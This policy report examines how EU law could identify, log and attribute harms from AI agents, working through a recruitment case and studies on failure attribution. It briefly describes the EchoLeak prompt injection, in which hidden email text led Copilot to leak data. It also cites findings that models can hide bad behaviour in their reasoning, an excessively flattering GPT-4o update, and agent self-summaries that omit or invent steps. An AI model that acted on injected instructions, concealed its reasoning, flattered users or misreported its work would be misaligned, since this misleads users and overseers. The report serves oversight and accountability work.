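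The wallets are not yet law. Parliament gave the plan a first approval in September, according to MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026), and EU leaders want a final agreement before the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*. The wallets would help less with the Canadian firm than with the Spanish one, unless the EU accepted an equivalent proof of identity from Canada.

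### What the law requires now

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect. Neither duty requires providers to identify the agent, and Chan and colleagues point out that someone who knows she is dealing with an AI system may still not know which one.

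The duty to inform also protects only people. When the recruitment agent contacts a job board's server or the document reader in Singapore, there is no person to inform, so the agent can pose as an ordinary browser without breaching that duty.

Articles 49 and 71 provide something closer to a product identifier. Before selling most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, a provider must register itself and the system in an EU database, much of which is public. The entry gives the name and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative, and the system's trade name and intended purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) reports that lawmakers included registration in their May deal on the Digital Omnibus, with changes to the requirements.

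The entry links the recruitment agent as a product to a legal person, but it doesn't cover individual runs. It also doesn't list private customers such as the Spanish staffing company, although public authorities generally have to register their use of high-risk systems. Coding agents and most other agents outside the high-risk category won't appear in the database.

Registration has the same timing problem as incident reporting. On the best reading, the Canadian firm doesn't have to register its agent before December 2027, and it may never have to if the agent keeps its exemption as an older system.

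Even a complete database would not help the applicant in Kraków if she didn't know which product to look up. Lawmakers could fill this gap with a small requirement that every decision a registered agent sends to a person include a reference to the agent's database entry.

### Whether identifiers should be compulsory

Voluntary identification will probably not cover the agents that authorities most need to trace. Meunier and Major say their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognize them. A law that merely required every agent to identify itself would have the same weakness, because an operator hiding in an unknown country could ignore it.

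Putting the duty on the services that agents need would be more effective. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks, for example, to ask for an ID before an AI system makes a large payment. A Spanish authority can enforce such a rule on a Spanish bank even when it doesn't know who runs the agent. Phone companies and messaging services could also ask for IDs from agents that contact many strangers. The services would still need a way to recognize unsigned agents, since software that poses as a person won't present an ID.

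Privacy is a serious objection. A permanent ID would work like a tracking cookie, since websites could compare their records and learn what an agent's user reads, buys and worries about. The company that issues the IDs would probably keep a list linking each ID to a user account, and hackers could steal that list or a government could demand it. Meunier and Major advise that keys represent a company or a role rather than an individual, and they warn against long-lived identifiers that are the same everywhere.

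Short-lived identifiers make it harder for investigators to connect events across sites and months. One compromise is to give the agent a different code for each website and let only the issuer link the codes. The job board would then see that the agent is valid and comes from the Canadian firm, but not which customer is behind it. An authority with legal grounds could ask the firm for the customer's name. This protects users from websites, but not from a dishonest issuer or a government that abuses its powers.

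Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman who asks her agent to find a shelter from a violent husband. She can read the shelter's website today without giving her name, and using an agent shouldn't change that. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how many requests they can make.

Openly released models raise a different problem because people who run them at home have no company to issue an ID. A strict ID requirement would exclude these users or push them towards the large providers. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically, as a possible template for self-run agents. But it only checks that the applicant controls the web address. A similar service for agents would let websites recognize a hobbyist's agent, but authorities would not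 learn the hobbyist's name. Checking names would cost money and exclude some legitimate users, while someone planning a crime with a downloaded model would be unlikely to apply.

Whoever runs the registry could gain considerable power. If banks and shops admit only registered agents, losing a registration could immediately shut a small firm out of its market. Meunier and Major's design avoids a central registry by having each operator publish its own keys, but it also allows websites to leave the checking to a company that filters their traffic. If a few such companies checked agents for much of the web, their lists of accepted agents could matter as much as an official registry. If a government ran the registry, officials could withdraw the registration of a critic's agent. Having several registries and a right to a quick appeal would reduce both risks.

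These objections rule out requiring every agent to carry an identifier, but they are much weaker for agents that move large sums, contact strangers in bulk or make decisions about people. One line in each rejection email, giving the database reference and the run number, would identify the recruitment agent. This wouldn't expose the applicant, and the only drawback for the employer would be revealing which software it uses. Someone could forge the line, but the authority could check it with the Canadian firm if the firm had kept a record of the run.

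## Logs: what must be recorded, kept and handed over

The Canadian firm can say what happened in run 81734 only if its software recorded the run and nobody has deleted the record. An **activity log** is a time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, actions and tool calls. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but it leaves much of their content unspecified. In the recruitment case, four companies on three continents each hold part of the record.

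### The duties to record and to keep

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, the logs should help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and should support the monitoring that the provider and the deployer must each do. Where relevant, the instructions for use must explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

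Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months. Other EU or national law can set a different period, and banks keep their logs under financial services law.

Six months is short compared with the ten years that Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation. An official investigating in 2031 could therefore read how the Canadian firm designed its agent in 2028, but might find no record of what the agent did in the winter before the investigation.

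All three articles are in the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed, so the starting date depends on the agent.

| Agent | When the logging duties begin |
|---|---|
| New recruitment agent, first sold in 2028 | Immediately |
| Recruitment agent first sold in 2026, with a significant design change in 2029 | With the change in 2029 |
| Recruitment agent first sold in 2026, never significantly changed | Never |
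| Agent in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot | 2 August 2028, for products first sold from then on |
| Older high-risk agent meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Coding agent outside the high-risk category | Never |

Most companies keep some logs anyway, to find faults and send bills. But until the duties begin, the AI Act doesn't stop the Canadian firm from deleting all its logs after a week.

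### What the text leaves open for agents

The Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a wanted person's face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

The provider of a recruitment agent has to work out which events are relevant. If it recorded only one line per applicant, with the time, rank and outcome, the log would omit the document reader in Singapore, where the CVs leaked. A log without tool calls would probably fall short of Article 12, since it couldn't help anyone notice that risk. It is much harder to decide how much of each call to record, and the Act doesn't specify this.

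The word "control" is harder to apply. If the Canadian firm stores the logs and the staffing company sees only a summary on a web page, the firm presumably controls them. If the staffing company can also export and delete them, both companies may have to keep them. The US laboratory may hold the only record of exactly what its model received and returned, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent, so Articles 19 and 26(6) do not apply to it. They also do not apply to a company whose sub-agent does part of the work, unless that sub-agent counts as part of the high-risk system.

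Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance on autonomous tool use. Companies have instead been waiting for technical standards.

### The standards in preparation

Two draft standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone out to national standards bodies for comment.

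*prEN 18229-1*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), would also require a provider that identifies a situation that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. A lost job offer is arguably irreversible, and a pattern of age bias might take a year or more to emerge. Keeping the recruitment agent's logs for six months would then not be enough.

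The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. If the agent should have invited an applicant to an interview and didn't, that omission could belong in the log.

The draft's definition of traceability is less helpful. Under this definition, logs should let an authority or provider verify that the system worked like the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose, but the recruitment agent could meet both conditions and still discriminate. The draft's examples of events, such as temperature readings and a device switching off, also suit a factory better than an agent that sends emails.

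CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the November 2025 text of the international standard, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, user requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and human interventions. Tool calls and sub-agents have no headings of their own, although a broad reading of "user request outcome" might cover both. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. For agents, that is a reason to record more at the start and cut back later, though the draft also warns that logging costs money and can slow a system down.

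Companies don't have to follow either standard, but a system that follows one can be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The timetable for the logging standards is tight. In October 2025 the European standards bodies allowed some AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment round goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments would have to wait for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that the shortcut covers six drafts and that the target was the end of 2026. But according to Marcelin's October 2026 timeline for the European Parliament,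 the bodies had by then published only the standard on quality management. The catalogue entries for the logging standards give May and June 2027 as publication dates, which would leave about six months for the Commission to complete its review and companies to adapt their software.

### What a useful record holds

Chan argues in *Visibility into AI Agents* that records of an agent's memory and reasoning can help explain why it malfunctioned, while records of its tool use show how it affected other people. A useful record for the recruitment agent would have at least seven parts.

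| Part of the record | Example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Rank these applicants for a warehouse job in Kraków" | Staffing company and Canadian firm |
| Model version | The exact model that answered, not just its brand name | US laboratory; the Canadian firm knows which model it asked for |
| Tool call | The request that sent a CV to the document reader | Canadian firm and Singapore company |
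| Response | The text that the document reader sent back | Singapore company and Canadian firm |
| Permission | The setting that lets the agent send rejections without approval, and who chose it | Staffing company, in its account with the Canadian firm |
| Sub-agent | The identifier of a second agent that checked references, and its task | Canadian firm, or another company if it runs the sub-agent |
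| Time | When each step happened, in one time zone | Every company, each by its own clock |

Nobody holds the whole record, so an investigator has to join the parts that each company holds. She can match entries by a common reference, such as the run number, if every company has stored it. Otherwise, she has to match them by time, and a clock that is two minutes slow could make a response appear to come before the request.

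The software around the model should write the log, not the model. A model that summarizes its own work may leave out a failed step or describe one that never happened, but the program that passes on a tool call can record exactly what it sent.

Storage costs are a weak excuse for keeping less. Suppose one customer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each log entry takes 5 kB, roughly two pages of plain text. That makes 10 MB a day, or about 1.8 GB in six months. Logs for 300 such customers would total about 550 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. If the logs also kept everything the model read before each action, at 500 kB per action, they would grow to about 180 GB per customer in six months, or about 55 TB for all 300. Storing that much would be a real expense, but a modest one for a company with 300 business customers.

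Chan suggests that outside services could ask for proof of logging before giving access to agents that people run on their own computers. But a user who intends harm can still switch off the log for activity that doesn't involve services that ask for this proof.

### Showing that nobody has changed a log

A company that fears a fine has a reason to edit its log. A **hash chain** makes such edits visible. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good function, even a tiny change to the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint.

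Each entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry, h(i) is its fingerprint, and || means "joined to". Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are usually written as 64 characters. The following example uses a toy function that anyone can check with a calculator. It joins the two numbers, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder.

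Suppose the agent gives applicant 17 a score of 62, applicant 18 a score of 85 and applicant 19 a score of 71. Each log entry is the applicant's number followed by the score, so the entries are 1762, 1885 and 1971. The chain starts from 0.

- h(1) = H(0 || 1762): dividing 1762 by 997 leaves **765**
- h(2) = H(765 || 1885): dividing 7651885 by 997 leaves **907**
- h(3) = H(907 || 1971): dividing 9071971 by 997 leaves **268**

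The agent rejects Applicant 18, who is 59, despite her high score of 85. Someone at the Canadian firm later changes the score to 35 to make the rejection look deserved.

| Entry | Original | Stored fingerprint | After the edit | Fingerprint that fits the edited log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1762 | 765 | 1762 | 765 |
| 2 | 1885 | 907 | **1835** | 857 |
| 3 | 1971 | 268 | 1971 | 762 |

An official who checks the edited log gets 857 for the second entry but finds 907 stored beside it, so she knows something there has changed. If the employee has also replaced 907 with 857, the second entry passes, but the third fails because its fingerprint should be 762 and the log still has 268. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate every later fingerprint.

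The employee can do that because the firm keeps the whole chain. The rebuilt log, with fingerprints 765, 857 and 762, passes every check. Only an outside copy of the original last fingerprint, 268, would expose the edit. If the firm had sent 268 to an independent time-stamping service on the evening of the rejections, the service's copy would not match the rebuilt chain's 762. The service would learn nothing about the applicants from that number. The firm could still rewrite the day's entries before sending the fingerprint, so more frequent copies give better protection.

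An outside copy also reveals if someone has cut off the end of the log, which the chain alone would not show. But fingerprints can't reveal events that the software never logged. If the agent's calls to Singapore bypassed the log, the chain would still be valid despite missing the leak. An investigator could discover the gap only by comparing the log with someone else's, such as the toolmaker's record of incoming requests. A valid chain also doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

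Article 12 doesn't require any of this. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation by "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously cover a provider editing its own log. The European draft standard has a clause on protecting logs, and a requirement to deposit fingerprints with an outsider would be easy to add to it.

### Getting logs from another country

An authority's position is strongest against a company in its own country. The Spanish authority can use its general powers to demand logs from the staffing company, because Article 74 extends the Market Surveillance Regulation to every operator under the Act, including deployers. It shouldn't matter that the servers are in Ireland if the staffing company can download the records from Madrid.

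The Polish authority can demand information from the staffing company too, but it can't enforce the demand in Spain. Article 22 of the Market Surveillance Regulation lets it send a reasoned request to the Spanish authority, which then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. The Spanish authority may refuse if the Polish one hasn't shown that it needs the information, or if answering the request would seriously disrupt the Spanish authority's own work.

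A reply within thirty days is quick for a public authority, but a log kept for six months can still be deleted before investigators obtain it. Suppose a new agent rejects the applicant in Kraków on 1 March 2028 and she complains on 1 June. The Polish authority needs two months to link the email to the staffing company and sends its request on 1 August. The answer arrives on 31 August and shows that the Canadian firm holds the tool calls. The firm may delete its records of the run from 1 September.

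Article 21 lets any competent authority send a reasoned request for the logs that a provider controls, even if the provider is outside the EU. The Polish authority could therefore have written to the Canadian firm directly if it had known about the firm in time. An authority can also send the request to the firm's authorised representative in the EU, which must have a mandate to provide access. The representative has to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the Act doesn't require it to keep a copy of the logs. If the firm refuses to send them, the authority can act against the agent in its own market.

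The US laboratory's records are harder to obtain. A national authority that lacks information "related to the general-purpose AI model" can ask the AI Office for help. That information clearly includes the model's test results, but it is uncertain whether it includes a log of one customer's requests. The laboratory may also have deleted the log by the time the authority asks for help.

The Singapore company's records are the hardest for the Spanish authority to get. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. But the staffing company connected the document reader itself, so the Canadian firm may have no contract with the toolmaker. If the toolmaker processes the CVs on the staffing company's behalf, the GDPR requires the two to have a contract that lets the staffing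 company check how the toolmaker handles the data. The Spanish authority would then depend on the staffing company to get the records from Singapore.

The EU has a faster system for electronic evidence, but market surveillance authorities can't use it. Since August 2026, the **e-Evidence Regulation**, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, has allowed judicial authorities in one member state to send orders directly to certain online service providers in another. A provider normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An order can also require the provider to preserve data for 60 days while the authorities prepare a request.

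These orders are available only for criminal proceedings and for carrying out the resulting sentences. They can expose private messages, so the safeguards come from criminal law. A judge or prosecutor must issue or approve the order, and for the most sensitive data the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. An agent that marks down older applicants normally breaks administrative or employment law, so the orders usually wouldn't be available. If an attacker had hidden instructions in a CV to steal data, a Spanish prosecutor could use an order to pursue the attacker, but the market surveillance authority couldn't start the process itself because its officials aren't prosecutors.

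Letting product authorities read private data across borders on the same terms would go too far for a case about a faulty ranking. A power only to preserve logs, like the one the AI Office already has, would be easier to justify. The Polish authority could order the companies to preserve the records in June, and the companies could argue about disclosure afterwards. Preserving data still affects privacy, so the order would need a time limit and would have to name the agent or run it covers.

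### Privacy and trade secrets

The most informative logs also intrude most on people's privacy. A full record of the recruitment agent's activity contains people's CVs, the agent's comments on them and the decisions of named recruiters. Under the GDPR, companies may keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and only for as long as they need it (storage limitation). Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves those rules in place, and data protection law overrides the six-month minimum for keeping logs where the two conflict.

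The GDPR doesn't set a number of months, so a company could use that exception as an excuse to delete logs early. On a more sensible reading, the legal duty to keep logs justifies keeping them for six months, and the GDPR mainly limits what goes into them. An applicant who asked the staffing company to erase her entry after two months would then normally have to wait until the six months were up. To keep the entry longer, the company would need a further reason, such as a pending complaint or the risk of irreversible harm.

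A company can record less by logging only the CV's fingerprint and a reference to the recruitment file, where the CV itself is kept. It can then delete the CV at the applicant's request without breaking the hash chain, which deleting a log entry would do. After the deletion, the applicant can still prove which document the agent read if she has kept an identical copy. However, a fingerprint can still be personal data, particularly if it is made from something easy to guess, such as a phone number.

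Chan suggests that recording an agent's use of a tool, without the inputs and outputs, may sometimes be enough. With such a log, investigators could trace the leak to Singapore, but the staffing company wouldn't know which applicants to warn. Discrimination is even harder to investigate with limited logs, because omitting every applicant's age protects privacy but makes age bias almost impossible to prove. Recording an age band instead of a date of birth would preserve most of the evidence and expose less personal information.

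Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold logs from an authority. Article 21 requires officials to treat logs as confidential but doesn't let a provider refuse access because the logs contain secrets. Secrecy matters more when the authority wants to share what it has learned, because the Canadian firm's most valuable asset may be its written instructions to the agent, and a complainant's lawyer might also work for a competitor.

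Officials can reduce both problems by requesting log data in stages. They could start with times, model versions and tool names, and request the content only for runs that look suspicious. If the log holds fingerprints in place of the sensitive text, they can check the whole chain at the first stage without reading any CVs.

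## Working out what caused a harm and who answers for it

The logs show an official what the recruitment agent did in run 81734, but she still has to find out why it did so and which company must answer for it. This work is usually called **attribution**, a term that covers three questions: which system acted, why it acted that way, and who is legally responsible. Investigators can answer one without being able to answer the others. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its models, but it is still disputed whether the AI Act makes the company responsible for an unreleased model. In the recruitment case, the law is clearer but the cause is harder to find.

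### What counts as one agent

To establish which agent acted, investigators first have to decide what counts as one agent. Suppose the Canadian firm has 300 customers, each filling four vacancies with a separate run for each vacancy, and each run has a main agent that starts three sub-agents to read CVs, check references and write emails. That could be counted as one product, 300 customer set-ups, 1,200 runs, or 4,800 agents if main agents and sub-agents are counted separately. The right count depends on the purpose. An order to withdraw the agent concerns one product, a fault in the staffing company's settings concerns one set-up, and a search for everyone harmed has to cover all 1,200 runs.

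Working out what caused a harm is harder when agents can be copied. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for agents, point out that people keep one identity for life, whereas agents can be cloned, forked into separate versions or merged. If two agents are identical clones, investigators can learn a lot about one by testing the other, as with phone chargers from the same batch. If an agent has been forked, they need to know whether the fault appeared before or after the split. If a company merges two agents, the fault may come from either. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want identifiers to track an agent's genealogy, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

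One missing record can break a family tree of this kind. If an agent starts three sub-agents and each of them starts three more, the run involves 13 agents. Suppose another company hosts one of the first three sub-agents and doesn't store the identifier of the agent that started it. Investigators then can't link that sub-agent or the three it started to the run, which is almost a third of the agents involved.

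The number of copies of an agent would matter much more if agents themselves could be held liable. One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that people own but only agents operate. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill of this kind, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Such a company could be sued, which might make others more willing to deal with it. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could use it to shift liability onto the agent, and note that existing law may be enough to keep people accountable. If each copy could become its own company, an authority might win a case against one of 4,800 companies and find that the company had no money.

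Under the current AI Act, duties fall on the people and companies behind an agent, so authorities can mostly avoid the philosophical question. They need to know which product version acted, in whose set-up, and which agent started it.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for working out why an agent caused harm. The method draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's last action back to training, supervision and company policy. It distinguishes three kinds of cause for incidents involving agents.

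**System factors** are part of the agent wherever it runs: its training data and human feedback, its learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the software that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding). **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out the choice, and they result from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term "cognitive errors" describes an agent's behavior and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

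Suppose the applicant in Kraków is 59 and the agent rejects her for a warehouse job despite giving her a high score. Each kind of cause suggests explanations that investigators can test.

| Kind of cause | Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The Canadian firm's standing instructions favor applicants who are likely to stay for ten years | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, record of changes |
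| Contextual factor | The staffing company asked for "a young team", or the document reader lost half of her work history | The user's instructions, the text the tool returned, the tool's version and errors |
| Cognitive error | The agent took a career break for a dismissal | The model's written reasoning, its answers and actions |

A model's written reasoning can help with all three, but it isn't reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that this reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, and that models can learn to hide bad behavior if training penalizes them for writing about it.

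Investigators may also have to rerun the incident, which requires the same model version, the same settings and sometimes the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in the model's answers. Even full access may not be enough to establish the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company had all the records but could only suggest that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had together caused the problem.

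### What incident reports leave out

Public incident databases contain almost none of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Outsiders still can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognized it as malicious and followed it anyway, so they can't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

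Ezell and colleagues propose that every report state the exact system version, the tools involved and the non-sensitive parts of the log, and that companies keep the full record for investigators. But they found that companies often delete records quickly. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. A biased ranking is unlikely to be flagged as misuse, so if the US laboratory had a 30-day rule, it would already have deleted the record when an applicant complained after three months.

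*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety. Ezell and colleagues don't claim that their list of causes is complete, and they present no trial showing that it helps investigators reach better answers. Officials can best use it as a checklist to avoid settling on the first plausible explanation.

### How well people and models find the fault

Researchers have tested whether people and language models can find the fault in a failed run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems where several agents work as a team. For each failure, the task is to name the agent at fault and the step where it made the decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success.

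Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the runs, or just under half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The language models of the time did much worse, naming the right agent in at most 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in at most 14.2 percent.

By October 2026, newer models had improved considerably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the same benchmark. On long runs, which average 29 steps, Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent 82 percent of the time and the right step 36 percent of the time. These percentages imply that the study used only 28 long runs, so a single run can change either figure by almost four points.

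In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much identifying the cause of a failure depends on the record. They collected 220 failed runs, with everything each agent received and what it produced, then removed parts of the record.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5, short runs | 67% | 51% |
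| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5, long runs | 82% | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, without inputs and background information | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs and the background information about the system, the models found the right step little more than half as often. This is a strong reason to log what an agent reads as well as what it does. When Chen and colleagues also let the software rerun the task from a suspicious point, accuracy in finding the step rose from 30 to 33 percent.

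Identifying the step that caused a failure is consistently harder than identifying the agent, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this gap with every method it compared. Knowing only the agent is still very useful to an authority, because different agents may belong to different companies. But the authority needs to know the step to prove the cause and to check that a correction works. At 82 percent accuracy, software would still identify the wrong agent in almost one run in five. That is good enough for deciding whose records to request first, but far too unreliable as the basis for an order.

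Discrimination is also harder to diagnose than the failures in these tests, which mostly involve questions with a known correct answer. A decision to reject an applicant has no such answer to check against, and a discriminatory run can look like a success. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer, accuracy in identifying the agent at fault fell from 66 to 59 percent, and accuracy in identifying the step where the failure occurred fell from 30 to 26 percent.

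However, the models' internal activity may contain information that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read this activity in seven small open models. On short runs, the classifier for one of them found the right step 48 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14 percent of the time. An authority could run such a model on its own computers without sending a company's confidential logs to anyone, although it would first need labeled examples to train the classifier.

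### When experts disagree about the cause

These scores assume that each failure has one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes that. The researchers asked three experts to label 289 runs independently, and the experts disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60 percent of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another accepts either order. The researchers also asked language models several times and collected the different answers, which matched the experts' views fairly well. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are.

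Chen and colleagues found "substantial agreement" among their experts on which agent was at fault, and somewhat less on which step. The experts had a rule that if one agent makes a mistake that a second agent is supposed to catch, and the second agent misses it, the second agent is at fault. The two studies measure agreement differently, but it's plausible that people agree more once someone has settled who was meant to check what.

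The choice of rule can shift the blame to a company on another continent. Suppose the document reader loses half of the applicant's work history, the recruitment agent's checking step misses the error, and she is rejected. The rule that blames the earliest decisive error puts the fault with the toolmaker in Singapore, while the rule used by Chen and colleagues puts it with the Canadian firm, even though the log is the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software failures, where a complete record can support several causal explanations and investigators may use a precise record to support the wrong one.

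Each company in a dispute could hire an honest expert who blames somebody else. Authorities would do better to list the plausible causes, state how many experts support each, and then apply the law's division of duties.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act gives each company in the recruitment case a different role. The table assumes that the high-risk rules apply.

| Company | Role | Main duties | Evidence it holds |
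|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | Model provider | Document the model; assess and reduce systemic risks if it is among the most capable | Training, tests and the exact model version |
| Canadian firm | System provider | Manage risks; ensure accuracy; document the agent; design it for human oversight | Standing instructions, software and logs |
| Spanish staffing company | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use; monitor the agent; inform applicants | Its own settings and instructions; applicants' files |
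| Singapore toolmaker | Supplier | Agree in writing with the system provider on information and access | What the tool received and returned |

Most of the responsibility falls on the Canadian firm, which has to ensure that the whole agent complies, including the model it rents. But roles can change. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the staffing company would become the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

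- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk agent that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such an agent, and the agent remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an agent that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general assistant to rank applicants.

The original provider then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but must help the new provider. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the staffing company used the laboratory's assistant to rank applicants despite such an exclusion, it would have no right under Article 25 to the laboratory's documents. That is fair to the laboratory,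 but the legally responsible company could then explain very little to an authority.

### Where the line between deployer and provider is unclear

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, illustrates the boundary of "substantial modification" with a retailer that buys a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to decide on promotions, feeds it staff performance data and adds analysis of video interviews, this is likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is much less clear if the retailer extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on last year's applications, or changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page.

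Changes that the original provider planned for don't count as substantial, so much depends, as Schnurr notes, on how broad the provider makes its initial assessment. If the Canadian firm assesses its agent with a wide range of tools, the staffing company can connect a document reader and remain a deployer. If the firm assesses it with no outside tools, the same connection could make the staffing company the provider. An authority should look closely at narrow assessments of products that the provider advertises as easy to extend.

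General assistants raise a similar problem. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a general assistant clearly becomes a provider. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company also becomes one if it makes the assistant available to all staff and a few people in human resources use it to summarize CVs or compare candidates. A strict rule could turn thousands of ordinary employers into providers without their noticing.

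Article 25 works least well when nobody chose the agent's new purpose. Suppose a company gives a general agent access to its email and files and asks it to "help with the backlog", and the agent starts sorting job applications. Schnurr argues that the rule on changed purposes is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behavior. According to Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps to classify the agent but doesn't identify its provider. The Commission said in the same draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. A sensible rule would make the company responsible once it knows, or should know, what the agent is doing and lets the agent continue.

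### When each company holds one part of the evidence

AI systems from different companies can also combine to cause a harm for which no company is responsible, because each has done its job. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The provider of the first system releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The provider had planned for the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the second system, which hasn't changed, now receives scores unlike those in its own tests, and it may miss patients who are getting worse.

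Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that duties to disclose information don't solve it. The written agreements that Article 25(4) requires between a provider and its suppliers are meant to help, though suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. But an agent may choose a web service while it is running, as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. The provider can't sign an agreement with a company it has never heard of, and that company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system.

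Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Each supplier would then get what it needs from its own suppliers. This is workable and more realistic than expecting the Canadian firm to negotiate with every website its agent visits. It would leave the toolmaker in Singapore outside the duty, since only the staffing company deals with the toolmaker. The think tank that published the paper received support or input for the series from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which supply many other firms and would benefit from a narrow duty.

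Limiting the suppliers' duties is easier to accept if the system provider can't use the suppliers' silence as an excuse. Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's basic task is to list everything its agent does to the outside world, including its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. If the Canadian firm lets its agent use tools the firm knows nothing about, an authority could reasonably treat that as a failure of the firm's own risk management. The authority could then hold the firm responsible without first proving which tool failed.

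### From a complaint in Kraków to a named company

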